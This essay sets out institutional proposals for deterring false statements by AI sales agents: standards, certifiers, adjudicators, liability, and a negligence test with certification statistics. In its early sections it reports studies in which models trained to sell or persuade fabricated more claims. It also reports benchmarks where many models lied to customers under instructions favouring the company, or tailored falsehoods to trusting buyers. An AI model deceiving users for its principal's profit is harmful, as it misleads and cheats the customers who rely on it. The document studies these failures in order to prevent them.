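# Making AI falsehoods unprofitable: truthfulness standards, certification bodies and legal liability

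## Why false statements by AI systems can pay, and what institutions could change

Companies now let AI systems sell products, handle refunds and answer questions, and some of what those systems tell people is false. One family of proposals would make a false statement cost the company behind it more than it earns. A standard defines which falsehoods count, an independent body tests systems and judges disputed statements, and the law makes somebody pay for those falsehoods. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long report by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI.

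In an invented example, an online shop sells a sun hat that blocks part of the ultraviolet light that hits it. The shop's AI sales agent tells customers that the hat blocks almost all of it, and the claim brings in an extra $40 per customer. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, and a buyer who gets sunburned will probably blame spending too long in the sun. So the shop keeps the $40, usually without any further consequences.

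Lying stops paying when the expected penalty plus the expected loss of future business exceeds the gain from the lie:

p × F + L > g

Here g is the gain ($40), p the chance that somebody detects the falsehood and traces it to whoever is accountable for it, F the penalty, and L the future business that the speaker can expect to lose. L is not multiplied by p because customers can leave without waiting for an official finding. If p is 1% and L is zero, F would have to exceed $4,000 to make a $40 lie unprofitable, which suggests why setting penalties is a separate problem.

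A system can come to make false claims without anyone at the shop making the decision to lie that the inequality seems to imply. If a developer trains a system on whatever closes sales, and false claims close sales, training will favour them even if nobody considers F or L.

### What happens when models train to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) at Stanford had two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one-paragraph pitches for real electronics listings from Amazon, with an instruction to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict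 the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked for misrepresentation in pitches for 1,024 products not used in training. El and Zou ran parallel experiments on campaign speeches and social media posts, and repeated all the experiments with a second audience built from demographic profiles instead of short biographies.

| Audience | Model and training | Gain in customers' choices (points above 50%) | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after |
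|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 3.99 | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 7.75 | 1.17% | 1.24% |
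| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 8.82 | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 7.09 | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The two numbers come from different training methods (rows three and four), and the 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more flagged pitches per thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. In two runs the original and trained models had the same rate, 2.54%, so the whole difference comes from the other run.

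The last row is much better evidence, because all three checks of the trained model came out above all three checks of the original. Misrepresentation also rose in every row of the table, which is some evidence even where the individual increases are tiny. Results outside sales are more mixed. Disinformation in campaign speeches showed no average change with the second audience, and Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training with either audience. Even in sales, Qwen's flagged pitches in the first row rose by more than half while sales hardly moved, so the falsehoods can't have helped much.

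El and Zou checked one result on people. They asked paid respondents which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the respondents chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

No simulated customer returned a product, wrote a bad review or sued. The expected penalty in the deterrence condition was therefore zero, so any gain was enough to make a false statement worthwhile. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

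A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect. The study used a different game and training algorithm, so it is not a replication. Each model played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. It was rewarded according to how far it moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the models made about one fabricated claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. After training, they also fabricated more in a simulated house sale, a task they had not been trained on. These results call for some caution because the same model served as both the juror and the auditor of the arguments.

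Wei and colleagues then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that the auditor spotted. In the deterrence condition, p corresponds to the auditor's chance of spotting a tactic and F to the deduction. The penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics by more than half, but it also reduced the models' gains in persuasive power. Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics, such as badgering the juror. Distortion of the facts was harder to reduce.

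Some models make false claims that benefit a company even without special training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced *KnownLieBench*, which tests 18 models in customer service. Each model first answers a neutral question, to establish that it can work out what the customer is owed. It then deals with the customer under private instructions that favour the company's finances and never mention lying. Rates of false claims ranged from zero, for GPT-5.5 among others, to about 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Incentives also led to deception in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents. In its tool-use tasks, they induced more deception than any other condition in eight of nine models.

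The customer-service test also provides evidence about p. Among the 11 models that lied fairly often, simulated customers with little trust in the agent caught 72% of the lies, while customers with high trust caught 32%. The models lied about equally often to both. The researchers had designed the trusting customers to check less, so the drop is partly built in and is weak evidence of how large it would be among real people. It is still plausible that people check less when they trust more, so if AI systems in general earn more trust, those that still lie would face a lower p.

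### Lies, honesty, truthfulness and negligence

A human liar usually disbelieves what he says, but it is often unclear whether we can ascribe beliefs to AI systems. Evans and colleagues therefore define a lie as a false statement selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. The hat claim is a lie by this definition if training preserved it because it sold hats.

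An honest system asserts only what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. To check whether a system met an honesty standard, an outsider would need a way to read its beliefs. Training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood can also produce a system that believes the falsehood and can therefore state it honestly. Wei and colleagues saw something close to this. When they showed their models a fixed set of fabricated claims, the versions with more persuasion training accepted more of the claims as genuine evidence.

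A truthful system rarely states falsehoods, whatever it believes. Evaluators can check its truthfulness by comparing its statements with the facts, without examining its internal workings. Truthfulness in this narrow sense almost never requires a system to volunteer information, and it can stay silent.

AI systems and their evaluators will both make mistakes, so Evans and colleagues aim their standard at negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, and that an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised as such. Applying this test takes some care, but evaluators don't have to establish a motive. The shop agent's claim about the hat is negligent if the agent had the hat's test results on file, but probably not if the manufacturer had supplied a convincing forgery of them.

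The scheme has five parties. The developer builds the system. The principal, here the hat shop, deploys it and sets its aims. The user is the customer who hears the claim. A certifier evaluates the whole system against the standard, normally before deployment, and an adjudicator rules on challenged statements afterwards. One organisation can fill several roles, and today there is often no certifier or adjudicator.

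### Why the restraints on human liars fit AI poorly

People lie much less than they could. Evans and colleagues attribute this to law, social norms and the difficulty of hiring others to lie for you, and they argue that each restraint is weaker when an AI system makes the statements.

Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive. An AI sales agent may have no intention that a court could recognise, and the people behind it never chose its words. Prosecutors can still pursue someone who deliberately set a system up to lie, or sue over carelessness, but Evans and colleagues expect these indirect routes to make the law less effective. Some statutes avoid this problem, such as Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices without mentioning intent. El and Zou based their check on sales pitches on this section. It may already cover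 a claim like the one about the hat, in which case the shop is protected more by a low p than by a gap in the law.

Social censure works on people because they care what others think of them. An AI system may not care, and it may not run long enough to have a reputation. If the public can find out which company deployed the system, they can blame the company instead. Even then, the company can plausibly say the lie was an accident, and it is hard for outsiders to prove otherwise.

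A shop that wanted to mislead ten thousand customers by telephone would need many staff who knew the script, and any of them might talk to a journalist. An AI agent can do it without accomplices, and at $40 per customer the shop clears $400,000. Exposure is even less likely if the agent adapts what it says to the listener. Evans and colleagues point out that a system can tell the truth to people who know a subject and tell falsehoods to those who don't, so a dermatologist who asks about the hat would get the real figure.

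### Why a higher standard may cost less for AI

Evans and colleagues give four reasons why a standard that punishes every careless falsehood might be tolerable for machines, though hardly anybody would want a law that held people to it.

Even scientists and lawyers, with years of training, sometimes make false statements by mistake. AI systems may eventually make fewer mistakes than experts do, but this was a forecast in 2021 and still needs to be shown in each field.

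Developers might also build systems that will not lie even when the principal orders it. Some newer evidence comes from a second part of the *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* tests, in which models had explicit instructions to deny customers what they were owed and to invent a reason. GPT-5.5 told no lie that the graders counted, and Claude Opus 4.8 told almost none, but 13 of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of cases. A developer can apparently get close to this property, at least in 64 English-language customer-service cases with a simulated customer, but most developers haven't. Even a clean score on such a test doesn't guarantee that no principal could ever make the system lie.

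False statements are also easier to check when an AI system makes them. A company can record everything its agent says and hand over the log when somebody complains, whereas recording everything a human employee says would be intolerable. Evaluators can test a system before it meets a customer, which they cannot do with a person, and can automate part of the work. If the standard is whether statements are true, they also don't have to prove harm, which in the case of the hat would mean tracing somebody's sunburn back to a sales chat.

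The last reason is that people have an interest in being free to lie, if only to protect their privacy, and that a body with power over human speech could do great damage if it made mistakes or came under political control. Rules that bind only AI systems leave people free to say what they like. They reduce the danger but don't remove it, because people increasingly get their information from these systems.

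### What each institution changes

The standard mainly affects p. Without a standard, the shop can argue that "almost all" is ordinary sales talk, and monitoring can't find violations because nobody has defined what counts as one.

An evaluating body raises both p and L. An adjudicator with access to the agent's logs raises p, because someone is more likely to catch the false claim and trace it to the shop. A certifier that can publicly withdraw a certificate raises L, because it gives a reason to leave to customers who would never have discovered the falsehood by wearing the hat.

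Liability sets F. It also affects the tracing part of p, because a rule that decides in advance whether the developer or the principal pays stops each from blaming the other.

Because p and F are multiplied, neither deters much when the other is low. A million-dollar fine deters nobody if no one can trace the lie. L is added separately, so in a market where buyers notice falsehoods and care about them, lost business could be a sufficient deterrent without court action. Evans and colleagues doubt that it will be, because customers choose between platforms on many features and truthfulness may not stand out among them.

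## Deciding when a false statement breaks the standard

A standard for AI statements could make any of four things an offence: causing harm, asserting something the system disbelieves, asserting something false, or asserting something false that a competent system would have recognised as false. Evans and colleagues weigh all four and choose the last, negligent falsity. The choice can change the verdict on the shop's sales agent. In each of the following invented cases, the agent falsely tells a customer that the hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light.

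| Circumstances | Harm (sunburn) | Disbelief | Falsity | Negligent falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the real test results and disbelieves its own claim. The buyer gets sunburned. | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| The same, but the buyer only wears the hat indoors. | None | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| The agent has the real test results, but training has led it to believe the claim. The buyer gets sunburned. | Violation | None | Violation | Violation |
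| The agent has a convincing forgery of the test results and believes it. The buyer gets sunburned. | Violation | None | Violation | None |

### Harm, disbelief and falsity as targets

Harm is the main reason people mind false statements, so it is natural to punish statements that cause it. A harm rule permits harmless falsehoods, such as an insincere compliment on how the hat looks, and it can cover true statements that leave the customer with a dangerously wrong idea. But harm is hard to prove. To win a case over the sunburn, the buyer would have to show that she relied on the claim, stayed out longer because of it, and would not have burned in a hat as good as the agent described. The overpayment is easier to show, but few people go to court over $40. Evans and colleagues expect the cost of proving harm to make such a rule expensive to enforce. Because harm comes later, a certifier can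 check before launch whether an agent makes false claims about hats, but not whether anyone will get sunburned.

A rule against an AI system saying what it disbelieves comes closest to prohibiting lies in the ordinary sense, and it forgives sincere mistakes. Unlike the other rules, it would also give people access to what the system knows if the system knew more than any evaluator, because it would have to report its beliefs even when nobody could check its answers.

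To enforce the rule, an evaluator has to find out what the system believes. A language model may give a customer one answer and an engineer another, and there is no agreed method for deciding which answer reflects its belief. Researchers can look for beliefs in the model's internal activity, but to validate that method they need cases where they already know what the model believes. Evaluators can partly rely on the model's behaviour instead, but even a right answer to one of the neutral questions in *KnownLieBench* doesn't establish what the model believed when it answered the customer.

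Evans and colleagues also object that an honesty rule rewards systems for coming to believe useful falsehoods. Suppose the shop pays a fine whenever its agent asserts something it disbelieves. The fines stop if the agent either drops the claim about the hat or starts to believe it, but only the second keeps the extra $40 per customer. Training that rewards sales and penalises disbelieved claims can therefore favour belief even if nobody intends it. A shop could also encourage the belief deliberately, by keeping the laboratory report out of the agent's files and supplying the manufacturer's brochure instead. The result may be worse than a lie, because the agent will carry the error into its other work, such as advising the shop on which hats to stock. Wei and colleagues found some support for this worry when models they trained to persuade came to accept more fabricated claims as genuine evidence.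 Those models weren't trained under an honesty rule, though, so the finding doesn't show how strong the effect would be under one.

A rule against false statements is the simplest to apply, and it gives the developer a reason to check facts before the agent repeats them. But it also punishes a shop that relied on a convincing forgery, or a medical assistant that repeated what every textbook said until a later clinical trial overturned it. The developer can't train away such errors and can only make the system say less, so people lose useful answers on every subject where certainty is hard to reach.

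A regulator would also learn little from finding that an agent had made false statements. A careful agent that makes a million statements a month and gets one in a thousand wrong commits a thousand violations a month, so the regulator needs other evidence to distinguish it from a careless one. A legal system can accept this if it treats payments for violations as a cost of doing business, as strict liability does, but then having to pay no longer implies wrongdoing.

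### The negligence test

To test for negligent falsehoods, Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators first settle what a statement claims in its context. An evaluator might read "almost all" as "at least 95%", for example.

They then put the claim through a ground-truth process, which yields an accuracy score from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The process could be a laboratory measurement for the hat, or an expert review for a contested scientific claim. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of how people judge claims about COVID-19, took its correct answers from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles.

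Next, the evaluators give the same claim to the benchmark systems, together with the information that the agent had. The benchmark systems' judgments yield a second accuracy score. If G is the ground-truth score, B the benchmark score and t the threshold, the statement breaks the standard only when

G < t and B < t

Suppose, again with invented figures, that t is 0.3 and a laboratory finds the hat blocks about half the ultraviolet light. The evaluators put G at 0.1. The agent had the test results on file, and benchmark systems that read the same file gave a B of 0.2. Both scores are below 0.3, so the claim is negligent. If the manufacturer had supplied a good forgery instead, G would still be 0.1, but benchmark systems that read the forgery might give a B of 0.7, and the claim would then be false but excusable.

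The test needs B because G alone would make it a plain rule against falsity, and it needs G so that it doesn't penalize a system for correct statements that benchmark systems rate as unlikely. For example, an agent might correctly tell customers that a cheap hat blocks more light than one from a famous brand. Benchmark systems might score that claim at 0.2 because the brand's reputation is so good, but the agent would still meet the standard if a laboratory result put G at 0.9.

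If the benchmark systems see only what the agent saw, the shop has a reason to hide the laboratory report from its own agent. Without the report, a benchmark system might judge the claim equally likely to be true or false, and a B of 0.5 would clear the shop even though its agent had stated a guess as a fact. Evaluators can prevent this by giving the benchmark systems whatever a competent sales agent would have looked up before making the claim. They could also raise the threshold for claims that customers can't check for themselves. Someone then has to list what an agent should consult in each trade, and that list will probably matter more than the exact value of t.

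The benchmark systems must also date from when the claim was made, so the adjudicator must keep old models in working order. A 2028 ruling on a 2026 claim, for example, needs systems from 2026. If every developer trains its systems to make sales, the benchmark systems may share the agent's bias, and each developer would be excused for a fault because it is common to the whole industry. An adjudicator can reduce this risk by choosing benchmark systems not trained to sell anything.

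### Ambiguous, bundled and hedged claims

Evaluators have a lot of discretion when they interpret a claim. A commenter on a forum post about Evans and colleagues' proposal complained that a fact-checker had read a claim by Donald Trump strictly and a similar claim by Joe Biden loosely. According to the commenter, the fact-checker treated Trump's claim as false because of a few counterexamples, but treated Biden's as merely an exaggeration. Whether or not the complaint was fair, evaluators face the same choice between a strict and a loose reading when a claim says "almost all".

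One way to limit the discretion is to ask a sample of customers what they understood, score how inaccurate the claim is under each reading, and weight each score by the share of customers who chose that reading. Suppose 80% of customers take "almost all" to mean at least 95%, which evaluators score at 0.05, and 20% take it to mean "a good deal", which they score at 0.9. The weighted score is 0.22, still under the threshold. With an even split it would be about 0.48, and the claim would pass even though half the customers were badly misled. A standard could therefore judge a claim by the least accurate reading that a sizeable minority adopts. This would give companies a reason to write clearly, but it would also lead to more findings against careless wording.

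Some statements contain several claims. If an agent says that a hat is light, comes from Portugal and blocks almost all ultraviolet light, and one of those claims is false, an average score would make the statement look mostly true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking research reports written by AI, marks a whole sentence as unsupported if any part of it fails. It uses whole sentences partly because automatic tools make mistakes when they split sentences into separate claims. Six independent claims that are each 80% likely to be true have only a 26% chance of all being true, so an adjudicator who scores each claim separately could pass every step by which a system leads a customer to a conclusion that falls below the threshold.

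A hedge changes what a statement claims. "The hat probably blocks almost all ultraviolet light" asserts a likelihood, so evaluators have to judge whether "probably" was justified. Evans and colleagues let a speaker reduce its risk of a violation by expressing less confidence. They suggest accepting any amount of doubt, and penalising only overconfidence, on questions evaluators can't settle. This protects cautious systems, but doubt can also mislead. If a well-informed agent says it has no idea whether the hat's dye irritates skin, a customer may well conclude that nobody has reported a problem. To catch this, an adjudicator would have to compare the doubt the agent expressed with the information it had.

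Numerical probabilities need an exception to the two-part test. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that the hat's coating will survive fifty washes, while the ground-truth process gives 90% and the benchmark systems give 30%. If the standard tolerates only 20 points of error, the agent fails both halves of the test because it is 30 points from each figure, even though its estimate is much closer to the ground truth than the benchmark is. Punishing it would teach systems to copy the benchmark even when their own estimates are more accurate. Evans and colleagues therefore exempt estimates that lie between the ground-truth and benchmark figures.

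### Weighing half-truths against flat lies

A threshold gives a yes or no for each statement. To judge a system on everything it says, or to scale a penalty, evaluators also need to know how bad each falsehood is. Evans and colleagues suggest the weight

(1 − accuracy)^a

where a higher exponent a makes slight inaccuracies count for less. Compare ten half-truths, each with an accuracy of 0.8, with one flat lie that has an accuracy of zero. With a = 1, each half-truth weighs 0.2, so the ten weigh 2.0 against 1 for the lie. With a = 4, each weighs 0.0016, and all ten come to only 0.016 against 1. The two sides balance at an exponent of about 1.4.

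If the exponent a is 1, the easiest way to improve a system's total may be to correct thousands of slightly loose phrases and leave the rare outrageous claim alone. If a is 4, 625 half-truths weigh as much as one lie. A sales agent that tells one half-truth to each of ten thousand customers then accumulates as much weight as 16 lies, so even a high exponent leaves some incentive to avoid small exaggerations on a large scale.

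The formula does not include what the speaker gained. An error about the hat's country of origin, which earns the shop nothing, gets the same weight as the ultraviolet claim if the two are equally accurate. If the penalty depended only on this weight, one high enough to deter the profitable claim would be far too high for the trivial one.

### Whether deliberate falsehood needs its own category

Negligence already covers most deliberate falsehoods. If training has kept a false claim because it sells hats, a benchmark system without that training can usually identify the claim as false. A separate category for deliberate falsehoods would matter mainly for the size of the penalty. One reason for a heavier penalty is that an agent that lies selectively can target the customers least likely to check, whereas honest mistakes reach sceptical and trusting customers alike. This makes p in the deterrence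 condition lower for selective lies, so a penalty large enough for mistakes will be too small for lies.

To use the heavier category, an adjudicator would need evidence that something had selected the falsehood for its benefits. The developer's records might show directly that a training run rewarded sales, the false claim became more frequent, and staff noticed and carried on. An adjudicator with access to the system can also run it again without the sales incentive. If the agent gives the right figure when asked a neutral question but the wrong one to a buyer, it can't simply have lacked the information. Further runs with different invented customers would show whether the agent gives dermatologists a different figure.

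Whether the errors favour the shop is also evidence. If twenty independent mistakes were each equally likely to help or hurt the shop, the chance that all twenty would help it is about one in a million. But mistakes are seldom independent, and a single exaggerated brochure from the manufacturer could account for all twenty.

Collecting all this evidence for one remark about one hat would take far more effort than the remark justifies. The category is probably worth having for patterns of falsehood, where reruns are easy and the same evidence covers thousands of conversations. If a standard required proof of selection for every violation, investigators would again have to search for motives, which is what makes an honesty rule so hard to enforce.

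### From logged statement to final ruling

Evans and colleagues propose evaluation in tiers, with cheap methods for most statements and expensive ones for the few hard cases. At the hat shop, everything the agent says might go into a log that the shop can't edit. A simple automated checker would compare the claims in the log with the product files and flag mismatches. A stronger AI checker, which can search for and read documents, would examine the flagged claims and any that a customer has challenged. A human panel would decide any cases still in doubt, and either side could appeal to a second panel.

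Recent studies give some indication of how much time and money it takes to check claims. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators each reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims from the records of AI research agents. A full pass took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per item, and the annotators' agreement before any discussion was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Difficult claims take far longer. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 hours of expert work on 944 claims from research reports, an average of about 25 minutes each. Their best AI checker built on GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim and was right 83% of the time. A version that checked related claims in groups of ten cost $0.21 and was right 76% of the time. Older tools that match claims against snippets of web pages cost almost nothing, but none was right more than 58.5%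 of the time on these claims.

Automatic screening raises many false alarms. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people labelled 300 claims without seeing the verdicts of an automatic fact-checker called VeriScore. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A shop that paid automatically for every "unsupported" verdict would often pay for statements that were fine.

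The screen clears most statements, so even if 97% of those are supported, it can miss many unsupported claims. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 factual claims a month and the screen flags 5,000. At the audit's rates, 3,250 of the flags would be right and 1,750 wrong, while 2,850 of the 95,000 cleared claims would be unsupported, so the screen would miss almost as many unsupported claims as it caught. The audit used a deliberately balanced sample, so its rates won't carry over exactly to ordinary sales chats, but an adjudicator should clearly send some cleared statements to the next tier at random.

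Narrower checkers can be more dependable on the claims they cover. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes one that traces numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the experiments they are supposed to come from. Its designers fixed the operating rules before anybody labelled a claim, and human annotators then confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It verifies only some claims, so the rest need another method. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in the study's sample appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but the right source didn't support them. A sales agent that quoted a different hat's rating would be making the same mistake, and a screen that only searched the shop's files for the number would miss it.

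Early rulings will sometimes be wrong, so the scheme has to treat them as provisional. Huang and colleagues built their set of test claims through a process like an appeals system. Each claim has a recorded verdict with reasons. When an AI checker disagrees, it has to submit evidence, and a human expert changes the record only if the new case is stronger than the old one. The experts' workload shrank with each round, from 621 claims in the first to 182 in the fourth, and the first round took about two thirds of their time. In a simulation where experts reviewed only half of the disputes, final accuracy on test claims with known answers was 85%, compared with 91% when they reviewed every dispute. An adjudicator with a small budget could therefore review a sample of disputes and still correct many errors.

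A provisional ruling against the shop could require it to correct the agent at once but postpone any payment until the deadline to appeal has passed. If the evidence later changes, the benchmark score protects a company that relied on the best information available at the time.

### Whether evaluators enforce truth or only credibility

Evaluators compare a statement with the output of a ground-truth process, such as a panel's opinion or a checker's verdict, because they can't compare it directly with the truth. A critic can therefore say that the standard enforces credibility rather than truth, since a system passes when its statements look true to the panel or checker. Where those judgements are wrong, training to meet the standard will push systems towards statements that look true, and a system may learn which false claims the process tends to accept.

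Popular errors are a harder case. If nearly everybody believes something false and would hate to hear otherwise, a system that contradicts it may get low scores from both the panel and the benchmark systems. A true statement would then count as a violation under the two-part test. The damage could spread, because a system that has to repeat one popular error must also avoid other true statements that conflict with it.

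A critic could add that certified systems may win more trust than they deserve. Customers may be less careful with an agent that has a truthfulness certificate, while the agent gets better at misleading them with statements that meet the standard. For example, an agent selling a hat could say that it is popular with lifeguards, which might be true, and let the customer infer that it blocks ultraviolet light.

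How much of this applies depends on the ground-truth process. A laboratory instrument can measure the hat's performance whatever the panel thinks, and anybody can look up a price or the terms of a refund. In those fields, credibility and truth closely match. They can differ much more on questions that can only be judged by asking people for their opinions, and a cautious adjudicator would let panels declare such questions unsettled and find no violation. In an online discussion of Evans and colleagues' proposal, one commenter suggested that people could choose among several competing evaluation bodies. That would make it harder for one body's blind spot to become everybody's rule, but it would do little about an error that all the bodies share.

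Adjudicators can also test their evaluators. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the ones their experts had to judge, which let them measure how often the experts were wrong. If a body did this regularly and published the error rates, customers could see how far to trust its rulings. The method only works where somebody can establish the answer independently, so it can't expose an error that the evaluators share with the people who set the test.

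Evans and colleagues rely partly on follow-up questions to deal with statements that are true but misleading. If a customer asks whether the hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, the system gives an explicit answer, which the standard covers. Few customers will ask, but testers can ask many such questions before the system goes on sale.

Despite these replies, the objection is still strong in fields where neither measurement nor documents can settle a dispute. One answer in *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session with the team behind the proposal, was that regulation first needs more groundwork on how to build and recognise truthful systems. That still seems right for fields based on opinion. Product specifications, prices and refund terms are a better place to start. A certificate that listed these as the areas it covered would mislead fewer people than one that simply called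 the system truthful.

### Evaluators who know less than the system

The hat is an easy case because a laboratory can learn more about it than the agent has. An agent that gives medical advice or writes research reports may be better informed than any of its judges. They may punish it for a true statement that they mistakenly think is false. If it is trying to sell something, it may be able to persuade them to accept its claims.

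Judging evidence is often easier than finding it, however, and evaluators can use AI too. *DeepFact* tested how much AI helps them. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI research reports on questions from their own fields. They mixed in 143 claims with known answers, including 120 in which they had planted a realistic error. Working without the study's AI checkers, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so they must have accepted many of the planted errors.

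The specialists then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons and could change their minds. After one round they were right on about 80% of the hidden claims, up from 61% before and above the checker's own 73%. They dropped a right answer because of the checker in only 2.8% of cases. After two more rounds, each with a stronger checker, they reached 90.9%. No comparison group looked again without AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

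The same results show that the approach fails when expert and checker are both wrong. This happened on 11% of the hidden claims in the first round of review, so the expert's errors stood. Later rounds must have corrected some of them, since the experts ended up wrong on only 9% of all the hidden claims. But an error that fools both may not be disputed and reviewed again until a stronger checker is available. The checkers were also trying to be accurate, and a company's AI that argued for its own sales claims would be less helpful.

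An adjudicator can have two AI systems argue opposite sides, as lawyers do in court. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 non-experts across several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

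The changes within the two groups differ by nearly nineteen points, but the debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead. A panel that is right 57.6% of the time is not much better than a coin toss and should not be imposing penalties.

Combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues regrouped answers from the same experiments and let each group vote, with more weight for confident members, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Individual judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A panel could rule only when its members are confident and treat other questions as unsettled, but most questions would then go without a ruling.

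The evidence for replacing the human judges with weaker AI models is poor. When neither model was given planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges made no significant difference, and pushing a panel of three copies of one model to reach consensus made it less accurate.

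Carro and colleagues found a likely reason in the panels' discussions. When the judges were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, and in mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion after the debate did not improve the human judges' accuracy. An adjudicator who uses AI judges would therefore do well to choose different models and record their votes before they confer. With human judges, it may be simplest to count the votes without holding a discussion.

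## Measuring whether a system is truthful enough to certify

Unlike an adjudicator, a certifier has to predict what a system will say, usually from a sample of its answers before launch. Nobody can check a certificate that simply calls a system "truthful", so the certifier has to vouch for something narrower. For the hat shop's agent, it might vouch for four things:

- Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's factual statements are negligent falsehoods, as long as customers ask about products, prices and refunds in roughly the same proportions as in last year's chats.
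- Testers spent 200 hours trying to make the agent say something dangerous, such as that a hat makes sunscreen unnecessary, and failed.
- When the agent says it is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time.
- If a customer asks about something false that the agent said earlier, it admits the mistake.

The standard limits dangerous claims separately because a rate counts all falsehoods equally. Random sampling is also a poor way to find dangerous claims when they are rare. To show that they make up less than one in a million statements, a certifier would have to check about three million without finding one. Testers therefore have to search for them deliberately. Finding none is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough, so the certificate should describe the search.

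The 90% claim is about calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A certifier needs about 380 statements made with 90% confidence to measure their accuracy to within three percentage points. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system can be calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar problem when training a small model to state realistic confidence. Two of the three trained versions said 29% for nearly every answer. This was more realistic on average than the original model's near-certainty, but it gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

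To test whether the agent admits mistakes, testers can catch it in a false statement and then ask it whether the statement was true. This matters for p in the deterrence condition, because asking again is the easiest check a customer has.

### How many statements a certifier has to check

Suppose the agent's true rate of negligent falsehoods is at the limit of 1 in 1,000. The chance that n randomly chosen statements contain none is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. A certifier who checks that many statements and finds no negligent falsehoods can be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, meaning that a system at the limit or worse would pass at most 5% of the time.

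This test also rejects many good systems. A certifier can reject fewer of them by checking about 19,450 statements and allowing up to 12 failures, which keeps the same 5% risk at the limit but takes six and a half times as much work.

| True rate of negligent falsehoods | Chance of passing: 2,995 statements, no failures | Chance of passing: 19,450 statements, up to 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
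| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | over 99.9% |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing the smaller test needs a falsehood rate of about 1 in 58,000. Taking the test repeatedly would be cheaper. A system exactly at the permitted limit has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the certifier has to count every attempt, including any with another certifier.

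The calculation assumes that the statements are independent. But an agent that gets one hat's rating wrong will probably repeat the error whenever that hat comes up. If 3,000 statements come from 300 chats and errors tend to recur throughout a chat, the sample may provide little more evidence than 300 independent statements. Finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100.

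The judge makes mistakes too. If it wrongly flags 1% of true statements, it will raise about 30 false alarms in the smaller test, so even a perfect agent would fail unless somebody reviewed the flags. If 1 in 2,000 of the agent's statements is false, one or two real falsehoods will be mixed in with those 30 false alarms. Huang and colleagues' experts needed 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, reviewing all the flags would take about 13 hours, which is feasible.

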